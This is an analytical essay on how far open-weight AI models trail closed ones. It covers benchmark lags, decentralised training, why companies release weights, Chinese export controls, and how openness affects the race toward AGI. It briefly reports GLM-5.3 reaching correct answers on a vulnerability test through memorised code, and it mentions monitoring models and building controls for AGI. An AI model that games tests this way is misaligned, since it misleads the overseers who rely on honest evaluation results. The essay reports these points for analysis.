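Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it was probably the best open-weight model at the time. Several groups then worked out which closed model it resembled. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's main index. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran their own tests.

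AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability in a program. The other requires the model to attack a simulated computer network from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, and quotes Zhipu AI's view of its model.

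| Test | Closest closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmarks, according to Zhipu AI | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's long cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

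The developer reports the shortest lag, and the test that requires the most sustained work shows the longest. AISI considers that test weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

The results differ partly because developers can train for public benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.8, at 91.4% against 90.9%. On PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in a different programming language that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Training for GPQA may not explain the whole contrast, because models that score above 90% on it have little room left to differ.

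A spring 2026 analysis found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It set target scores for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when closed and open models first reached each one. Open models were 4–6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

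Models can also memorise test material without anyone intending it. The security firm Irregular hid vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked Zhipu AI's next model, GLM-5.3, to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can more easily spot the changes. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorisation makes the measured lag too short only if it helps open models more.

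The 8–10 month lag on private benchmarks could be an overestimate. People who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can make a model perform worse than it should. Some private tests are also not fully private. For example, OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and this could have raised closed models' scores. The lag is probably still longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, but nobody knows exactly how much longer.

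The lag also varies by type of task. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about where closed models had 6–7 months earlier on an index of cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Kimi K3 ranked first on WebDev Arena, which tests web page design, ahead of Fable 5, but on FrontierMath it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

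A developer can therefore make its model look better through its choice of tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none tested serious mathematics or handling very long texts.

Few of these comparisons account for cost, which can favour either side. scaling01 argued that Kimi K3's score overstates its ability because the model is very large and needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. However, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on short tasks that both could reliably solve. A user with a fixed budget could therefore give GLM-5.2, the open model, more attempts.

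### Whether open models are catching up

Open models seem to have gained ground in cybersecurity. AISI measured lags of 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025, compared with 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026. Barry's later figure of 6–7 months comes from different tests, so it does not show that the lag has grown again.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Open models soon matched at least part of Mythos Preview's jump. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had a strong ability to build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) without human help. Less than six months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos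 Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, make a broader claim. Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they divide the history of language models into three eras and give each its own benchmarks. A closed model opens each era with a new kind of ability, and they measure how long open models take to match it:

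- In the era of early scaling, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, well over a year after its release.
- In the reasoning era, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 after 8.5 months.
- In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era, and that the gap reopens whenever a new era begins. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which models and benchmarks represent each one. If GPT-5.2 marks the start of the agent era, the catch-up took six months instead of 4.8. On Raschka's index, the original R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning models after 130 days, about half the time SemiAnalysis found. The estimates differ because that version of R1 was still 12 points behind on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks.

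A shorter catch-up time also may not mean a smaller difference in ability. Cloutier and colleagues found that the leading developers released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era, while OpenAI and Anthropic released one every 51 days in the agent era. The catch-up time of 8.5 months in the reasoning era therefore covered about two releases, and the current 4.8 months covers nearly three. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview. This may be why the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

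Extending a trend line from a single index is even riskier. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) projected that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, which had been shrinking since 2024, would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because when he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the lag Raschka measured was three months.

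### After Claude Fable 5.2

By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Raschka gave Fable 5.2 a score of 368, the highest of any public model, and gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. A closed model had reached that score 177 days earlier, so Ergo was about three months further behind closed models than Kimi was, even though Amazon is far richer than Moonshot.

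Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) is less favourable to open models. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. In June, the best closed model led GLM-5.2 by nine points on the same index, but the two gaps are not comparable because Artificial Analysis had since added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model invents facts.

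The nine-month estimate that Tom's Hardware reported is a forecast based on American companies making distillation harder and the United States tightening its chip controls. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, but only for Fable 5.1. Nobody will know how far open models trail Fable 5.2 until one matches it.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

These lags are all measured from the day a closed model was released, but its developer must have had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February.

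Open developers also take time to release a model, so the lead at the end of training is:

true lead = public lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

If an open model trails a closed one by four months in public, but the closed developer waited 114 days before release and the open developer waited 30, the closed developer's true lead is nearly seven months. The 30 days is only an illustration, but scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add about a month to the gap. If both sides wait equally long, the public lag roughly matches the true lead.

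Epoch AI warns that its index leaves out models without enough public test results, and that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Recent examples are Anthropic's three unreleased models and the one that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Outsiders cannot tell when such models gained their abilities, so they cannot calculate how far open models lag behind them.

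Public scores can be misleading, as they were for a few weeks in 2024 when open models drew level with closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI was already developing its reasoning models. It released o1-preview seven weeks after Llama came out, and closed models were ahead again.

### What a steady lag implies about who is first

If open-weight models remain six months behind and AGI arrives through the same kind of progress, a closed developer will build it first and an open-weight version will follow about six months later. This lag is the best evidence for the race argument's conclusion, because it comes from dozens of models over more than three years and does not depend on any theory of why closed developers lead.

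The lag between open and closed models does not prove that secrecy keeps closed developers ahead. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the lag would fall to zero without any developer becoming more or less capable.

A short lag also does not show that open developers could have made the same progress by themselves, because they have had closed models to copy. Even if the lag kept shrinking, an open model would not necessarily take the lead, because open developers would have no more advanced model to copy once they caught up.

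Past lags would also be a poor guide if AGI required an idea that the leading companies do not have. Every comparison here starts with a result that a closed model achieved first on an existing test. An open group with a different approach might score badly on those tests until its system began to work, as Goertzel expects of his own system.

The comparisons always use the best open-weight model available, and a company made that model in each case named here. Projects that work in public are further behind.

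## What open collaborative projects have built, and who makes today's open models

In July 2026, Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap* ranked the developers of open models, and every developer it listed was a company. It put Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) in the top tier, with DeepSeek and Alibaba close behind. Lambert and Brand thought an American company, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection AI, might join the group by the end of the year.

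### Private work, published afterwards

The four leaders train their models in private and publish the finished weights. Most Chinese developers don't release their training data or code (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). Outsiders can use and alter the models but had little chance to help make them.

These companies are also well funded. Zhipu AI listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by August its market value was roughly $80 billion. Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* also reported that it had annual recurring revenue of $1 billion and a data centre with at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips. Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal and wants 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

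The lag of a few months between open and closed models therefore mostly measures how well one group of companies keeps up with another, and is weak evidence that open collaborative projects could do as well.

Some of these companies' advantages would be hard for an open project to copy. After visiting Chinese laboratories, Brand described teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who all wanted to make one model very good and had no side projects. A company can assign 200 people to a single model, whereas volunteers choose what they work on. A Moonshot engineer also told Lambert that it helps to be catching up rather than trying to push the frontier.

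Open collaboration supplies many of the tools. One is vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, which began at Berkeley and now has contributors from many organisations. Work on vLLM, like work on Linux, is easy to divide. Brand said that developers of open models now share weights with partners early, so that vLLM can support a new model by its release day.

### From OpenCog to Apertus

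OpenCog is the project closest to the original argument, because its members wanted to build AGI itself. Goertzel and his colleagues started it in 2008 with code from his company Novamente. Its central component is a shared memory called the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a network of linked concepts. Separate programs for logical reasoning, finding patterns and learning read from and write to this memory, so each can build on the others' results.

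The developers used OpenCog to control animals in virtual worlds, analyse genetic data and run some of the robot Sophia's conversation. They did not get close to general intelligence. They eventually decided to rewrite it as Hyperon, and released an early version in 2024. Neither system has produced results on general benchmarks comparable to those of the leading language models, though Goertzel could reply that those benchmarks suit language models. After 18 years, there is still no demonstration that would persuade a sceptic.

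Open groups have done better when they copied something that already worked. In July 2020 a few programmers who had met on the chat service Discord founded EleutherAI and set out to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had described but not released. They assembled a large public dataset, the Pile, and trained GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, in 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022. It was then the largest model of its kind that anyone could download, but it was less than an eighth the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI had the skill to build these models but depended on Google and the cloud company CoreWeave for processors.

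BigScience, a year-long workshop that the company Hugging Face coordinated, did train a language model as large as GPT-3. More than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries took part. The French government gave them time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, where they used 384 processors for less than four months to train the model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. BLOOM handled 46 human languages, many of which companies had neglected. But it came out in July 2022, two years after GPT-3, and was generally weaker in English.

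BLOOM's contributors divided the work much as the comparison with Linux would suggest. Hundreds of people chose data, wrote tests and debated the licence, while a small engineering team managed the training run. BigScience's successor, BigCode, trained smaller models for programming.

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to train Apertus on its supercomputer, and released the model in September 2025 with its data and code. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The developers left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even if the pages were collected before the owners asked.

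Training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the rule of thumb for compute. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which was eight months older and much better at mathematics and reasoning. A shortage of compute for the final run therefore cannot explain why Apertus was weaker. DeepSeek had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason, and the Swiss team had not. DeepSeek also used its compute more efficiently, through a mixture-of-experts design, and had probably run many more experiments beforehand.

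Olmo 3, which Ai2 released two months after Apertus, did include reasoning training. Its largest version came fairly close to R1 in competition mathematics with about a quarter of the compute. That result came partly from distilling stronger open-weight models, so the best fully open models depend partly on companies that publish weights. Ai2 is a non-profit whose own staff do most of the work, so Olmo is a better example of full openness than of collaboration among strangers.

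| Model | Date | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Main source of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 1.5 × 10^22 | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 5.8 × 10^22 | CoreWeave |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10^23 | French government |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Swiss government |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Ai2 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | Began August 2026 | 2.7 × 10^24 (planned) | A private foundation |

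Open collaborative projects now train models with far more compute than they once did, but companies have increased their compute faster. Training BLOOM took about a sixth as much compute as training PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. Training Apertus took about an eightieth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. Most of the projects also depended on a single donor with a supercomputer, and a donor that supports one training run may not support the next.

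### A "CERN for AI"

A government project could in principle be both well funded and open. Many proposals are modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and still fund jointly. CERN publishes its results, and no company has built a rival to its largest machine.

In March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for AI, petitioned for a public research facility with 100,000 AI processors that would produce open models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, later estimated that a European CERN for AI would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also made the comparison to CERN when she announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

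The think tank's figure comes to at most €12 billion a year, whereas Anthropic already spends nearly $10 billion a quarter. CERN's annual budget would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's spending. Governments could afford much more, but to keep pace they would have to go on raising the budget quickly, which parliaments seldom do for science. Governments are also slow to build. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008.

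Each of the gigafactories would have about as many processors as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. But they are meant to serve many companies and researchers, so no single open project could count on using all the processors in one.

Public money also doesn't guarantee openness. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, which would presumably be secret. Some versions of the CERN idea would restrict access to the most capable models for safety. A government that had spent tens of billions to lead the world would be as tempted as a company to keep its best work private.

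None of these proposals has yet produced a frontier model. They still matter to the race argument, because whether open projects can raise comparable resources depends on political choices. Governments could make different choices, although nothing so far suggests they will in time.

### Training over the internet

Contributors could also supply the processors. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation spreads a run over several of its own data centres. In decentralised training, many people or companies contribute machines, and no central body coordinates them. No project has yet fully decentralised its training.

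The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, each group of processors works on a different batch of text and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then exchange and average these changes before any of them starts the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that if people did this at home for a model with 671 billion weights, uploading at 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years.

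Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, got round this with a method that works in rounds:

1. Each participant starts with the same weights and trains alone for 30 steps on its own share of the data.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference contains everything it learned in that round.
3. It compresses this difference by keeping only the largest changes. It saves what it left out and adds most of that to the next round's difference, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets through.
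4. It uploads the result. Everyone downloads the chosen participants' updates, averages them and applies the average, so all the copies match again.

In symbols, where θ is the full set of weights, Δ̂ is one participant's compressed difference, R is the number of participants chosen and α is a step size (1 for most of the run), a round changes the weights as follows:

θ(new) = θ(old) − α × (Δ̂₁ + Δ̂₂ + … + Δ̂_R) ÷ R

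The software divides the difference into blocks of 4,096 numbers, each of which would take 131,072 bits to send at 32 bits per number. It keeps only the 64 largest numbers in each block and uses 2 bits for each number's rounded value and 12 bits for its position. This reduces the block to 896 bits, about 146 times fewer. For a model with 72 billion weights, an upload shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Since participants exchange updates only once every 30 steps, each uploads about 4,400 times less data than it would by sending every change uncompressed after every step.

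Contributors could join or leave at any time without approval. Some might therefore send useless or harmful updates, especially since the project rewarded participants through a blockchain. To guard against this, a program called a validator tested a sample of the updates in each round to see whether they improved the model's predictions. If an update helped more with other data than with the data the validator had assigned to the participant, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and its score fell. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the average.

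Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on several tests of common sense. Covenant's results are impressive for a model whose trainers were spread across the internet, and the previous decentralised models in the comparison did much worse. But Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and later developers had much better training data to choose from, so some of Covenant's efficiency probably comes from its data.

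Although participation was open, ordinary people could not take part, because Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. Their figures also imply that, on average, no more than about 25 participants contributed at once, since each processed about 393,000 tokens per step and the run lasted at least 110,000 steps.

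### Home computers and a divided model

Pluralis, a company that wants to use cheaper machines, splits up the model itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company divided a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven stages, with each machine holding only one. Each batch of text passed through one machine per stage, and the corrections came back along the same route. The developers compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background, so none had to stop and wait.

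The run lasted 40 days and used 500 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributing machines, most with consumer graphics cards, which is far fewer than the thousands of processors in Fair Observer's account. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the software rerouted work around those that had left. The network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional data centre would have with the same computing power, and the finished model was almost as good as one trained centrally.

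Pluralis may not want to publish weights. It plans for no contributor ever to hold the whole model, so that the people who trained it can own it together and charge for its use. That would be open collaboration without open release, the reverse of what Meta did with Muse Glimmer. In this run, though, Pluralis hosted the services that saved copies of the model and admitted new machines, so it had far more control than any contributor.

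The compute in both runs is easy to estimate:

- Covenant-72B: 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP
- Pluralis-8B: 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

If Epoch AI's speculative figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is right, Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B and 19,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Marin's planned run is more than five times the size of Covenant's.

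### How far the method can grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI concluded that training at frontier scale over the internet was probably technically possible, but doubted that anyone could gather enough computers. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B have not kept up that pace, since Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier runs used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

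To see how long such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own machines, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

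From these cases, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but thought they were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Volunteers ran Folding@home, but a network at the top of that range would need contributors who owned billions of dollars of hardware and, like Bitcoin miners, expected a return. It would therefore be another well-funded actor.

Adding participants also makes training less efficient. In one set of experiments, going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that penalty recurs with every eightfold increase, 10,000 participants would need

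1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. Nobody has tested this at such a scale, so the true figure could be quite different.

Companies can also adopt any improvement in decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues expect them to do so quickly and to keep their lead, because they still have far more processors. Prime Intellect, a startup known for decentralised runs, trained its larger INTELLECT-3 model centrally. Decentralisation may be more useful for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, because machines can generate practice answers separately and send back only the text. More than 800 contributing machines did this for INTELLECT-2. But Kryś and colleagues noted that INTELLECT-2 scored slightly below its starting model in later tests, and it wasn't clear whether decentralisation was the cause.

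### Why companies publish weights

Companies make the strongest open models, so how long the public will keep getting them depends on why those companies publish. Most companies give their models away to sell something else or to win a market position they could not get by charging.

Meta had clear reasons to release its AI model openly in 2024. Unlike Microsoft and Google, it had no large cloud business through which to sell AI. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* compared Meta's plan to Google's with Android, which gave Google influence over the whole mobile industry. Mark Zuckerberg resented the rules and fees that Apple imposed on Meta's apps and did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way.

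Despite those reasons, Meta kept its next models closed after Llama 4's poor reception. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* called the release of Muse Glimmer in August 2026 a return of sorts. The Standard's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark in October. Meta's retreat from openness lasted little more than a year.

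Lambert thinks that Alibaba's small open models bring developers to its cloud business, and that this opportunity explains why the company has done better with small models than with large ones. Nvidia is betting that customisable models will increase demand for its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. That may be the most durable motive, because Nvidia can profit whichever developer wins.

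Moonshot, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek have less to sell besides their models. ChinaTalk argues that publishing weights and designs won them trust, customers abroad and a reputation, at some cost in revenue. Foreign businesses reluctant to send data to a server in China can run the models themselves. The strategy seems to have worked, since in July 2026 Chinese companies' open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems.

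Once an open model is popular, its developer wants a share of the money it earns. Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to it, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Meta set the same threshold for Muse Spark. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, though in August DeepSeek raised the price of its own service by up to four times. The revenue limits mainly stop cloud companies from competing with the developer, and researchers and small firms can still use the weights freely.

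### Who could stop

Alibaba has already gone back and forth on releasing the weights of its largest models. In July 2026 Lambert called it a big change when the company said its next large model, Qwen3.8-Max, would be open-weight. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company launched a successor, Qwen4-Max, in November and kept its weights closed. Alibaba promised to make smaller versions available soon. A company can keep up this policy for years, since the small models attract developers and the best one earns money. If other companies copied it, people would still have plenty of open models, but none near the frontier.

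Other Chinese developers have delayed or weakened their releases because of what the models could do in a cyberattack. Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published them on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the company used the intervening time to review the model's security and warn organisations about vulnerabilities. A two-week delay hardly affects the lag, but it showed that the company would hold back a finished model for safety.

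Moonshot took cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. It reports that the published model solved 81% of the problems in an internal test, and that an unrestricted version solved 90.5%. So Moonshot had a more capable model, at least in this field, than the one it released. Public tests may increasingly understate what developers of open models can do, as they already do for closed companies.

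The Chinese government could stop several open-model developers at once. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a commitment. Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for security and control in that speech, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

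On 16 October the government published a draft list of technologies that companies could export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk, the list would cover the weights of any model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold, but Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold. The ranking criterion is vague enough to cover almost any model worth publishing.

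However, the draft exempts technology that is already public, and the government promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk pointed out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The rule was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Exporters already have to register the technologies on the list, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of that duty as unsettled.

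The draft had not ended the publication of very large models by 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Twelve days later Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion. The draft may have influenced Alibaba, but so may worries about hacking or the wish to charge for its best model.

If the Chinese companies did stop, Meta, Nvidia and a few American startups would probably become the main source of open weights, though they could stop too. People could keep using and improving the weights already published, but those models would quickly fall behind. At METR's estimated pace, a model that matched the leaders today would handle tasks only about a tenth as long as theirs a year later. Kryś and colleagues thought that decentralised training could become especially important if the usual open-weight developers turned to closed models. People who wanted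 a newer open model would then have to rely on projects like Marin, Olmo, Apertus and Covenant, which have so far used a small fraction of the leaders' compute.

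## Whether open release speeds up development and tightens the race

Even if a well-funded closed developer will reach AGI first anyway, open release could help it get there sooner, because it can use what others publish. Open release could also shrink its lead or put more rivals close behind it. Either effect can occur without the other. If a follower publishes an idea the leader can use, AGI could arrive sooner with the developers still finishing in the same order. A release that helped only the followers would shrink the lead without changing the date.

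### The arrival date

Bostrom thought openness would plausibly speed up AI development, though only modestly. Anyone can use published methods at almost no extra cost, and researchers in different organisations duplicate less work.

His formula for research groups gives a rough sense of how much duplication slows research. Suppose four firms each employ 100 researchers, AGI requires five ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of 0.01 per year. If the firms keep everything secret, the first to collect all five ideas takes about 15 months on average, compared with about seven months if they share every idea immediately.

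The counter-argument is that firms might spend less on research if they all had to publish, because they pay for it partly in the expectation of profiting from knowing things their competitors don't. In the example, sharing would no longer be faster if the four firms cut their combined staff from 400 to about 185. Real firms share less perfectly than the firms in the example, so a smaller cut would be enough to cancel the speed advantage.

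Bostrom could not say whether a rule requiring openness would speed up progress or slow it down. He thought a single developer choosing to publish probably speeds it up, especially if the developer publishes theory, because other firms keep most of their reasons to invest. He was less sure about giving away a product that competes with commercial ones. Many of today's open-weight models are such products.

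DeepSeek published its methods as well as its weights, and other developers soon used them. Moonshot AI built Kimi K2 around DeepSeek's memory-saving design, MLA, and Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with a modified form of its reinforcement-learning method, GRPO. Closed developers rarely say what they borrow, but Dario Amodei predicted in January 2025 that American laboratories would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency improvements to much more expensive training runs. If they did, DeepSeek helped the leading developers build their next models sooner.

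DeepSeek-R1 also affected OpenAI's release schedule. A week after the model came out, Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The public got new models earlier, though OpenAI may not have finished them any earlier.

Price competition from open models has not stopped closed developers from increasing their investment. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites research that puts the prices of open models 70–90% below those of equally capable closed models. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, when investors feared that R1 would reduce demand for chips, but Anthropic and OpenAI are still multiplying their spending on compute every year. They might have spent even more without open competitors.

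Björkegren also studied how markets moved around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Businesses may borrow to build their own systems on open models, which would push yields up, but other explanations fit too. His results for technology shares were too noisy to show whether investors thought open releases would hurt those companies. Public forecasts of when AGI would arrive shifted similarly around both kinds of release, so forecasters do not seem to have thought open releases brought AGI closer than closed ones did.

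If open release brought AGI sooner, there would be less time to make it safe. Safety researchers already publish much of their work, so Bostrom expected extra openness to speed up other AI research more than theirs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that when developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so researchers learn less about making one generation of systems safe before the next arrives. On the other hand, advanced AI might benefit more of the people alive today if it came sooner, since nearly 1% of them die each year. Bostrom thought openness would change the date too little for either point to matter much, and he worried more about how far ahead of its rivals the leading developer would be.

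### Six months of safety work

Bostrom expected openness to bring competitors closer together by giving them all the same algorithms, which would leave the leader less time for safety work. In his example, a developer has a working AGI but needs another six months to design, install and test a way of controlling it. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but one with only a month's lead has to skip it or let somebody else overtake it. If there are many close competitors, at least one of them will probably be willing to skip the work.

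The best open-weight models are roughly three to ten months behind the best closed ones, so six months of safety work could use up all or only part of a closed developer's lead over them. But a leader's nearest rival is usually another closed developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic were to each other in April 2026. Neither company could have stopped for six months without losing its place, mainly because of competition from the other company rather than from open models.

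Open models matter more if the closed leaders agree to stop together. Open developers would then be next in line to reach artificial general intelligence, so the agreement would delay it by roughly as long as they trailed the leaders. The delay might be somewhat longer, because developers that learn from the leaders' models would progress more slowly once those models stopped improving.

A safe system may also be slower or less capable than an unsafe one. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower. A real example is OpenAI's monitoring of what its models do during training and testing, which it extended in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

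If a developer's compute triples every year, a 20% cost on all of it would set the developer back by

log 1.2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.17 years

or about two months. A hundredfold slowdown would set it back by more than four years. A developer with a lead of a few months could therefore afford the monitoring but not Bostrom's slow AI.

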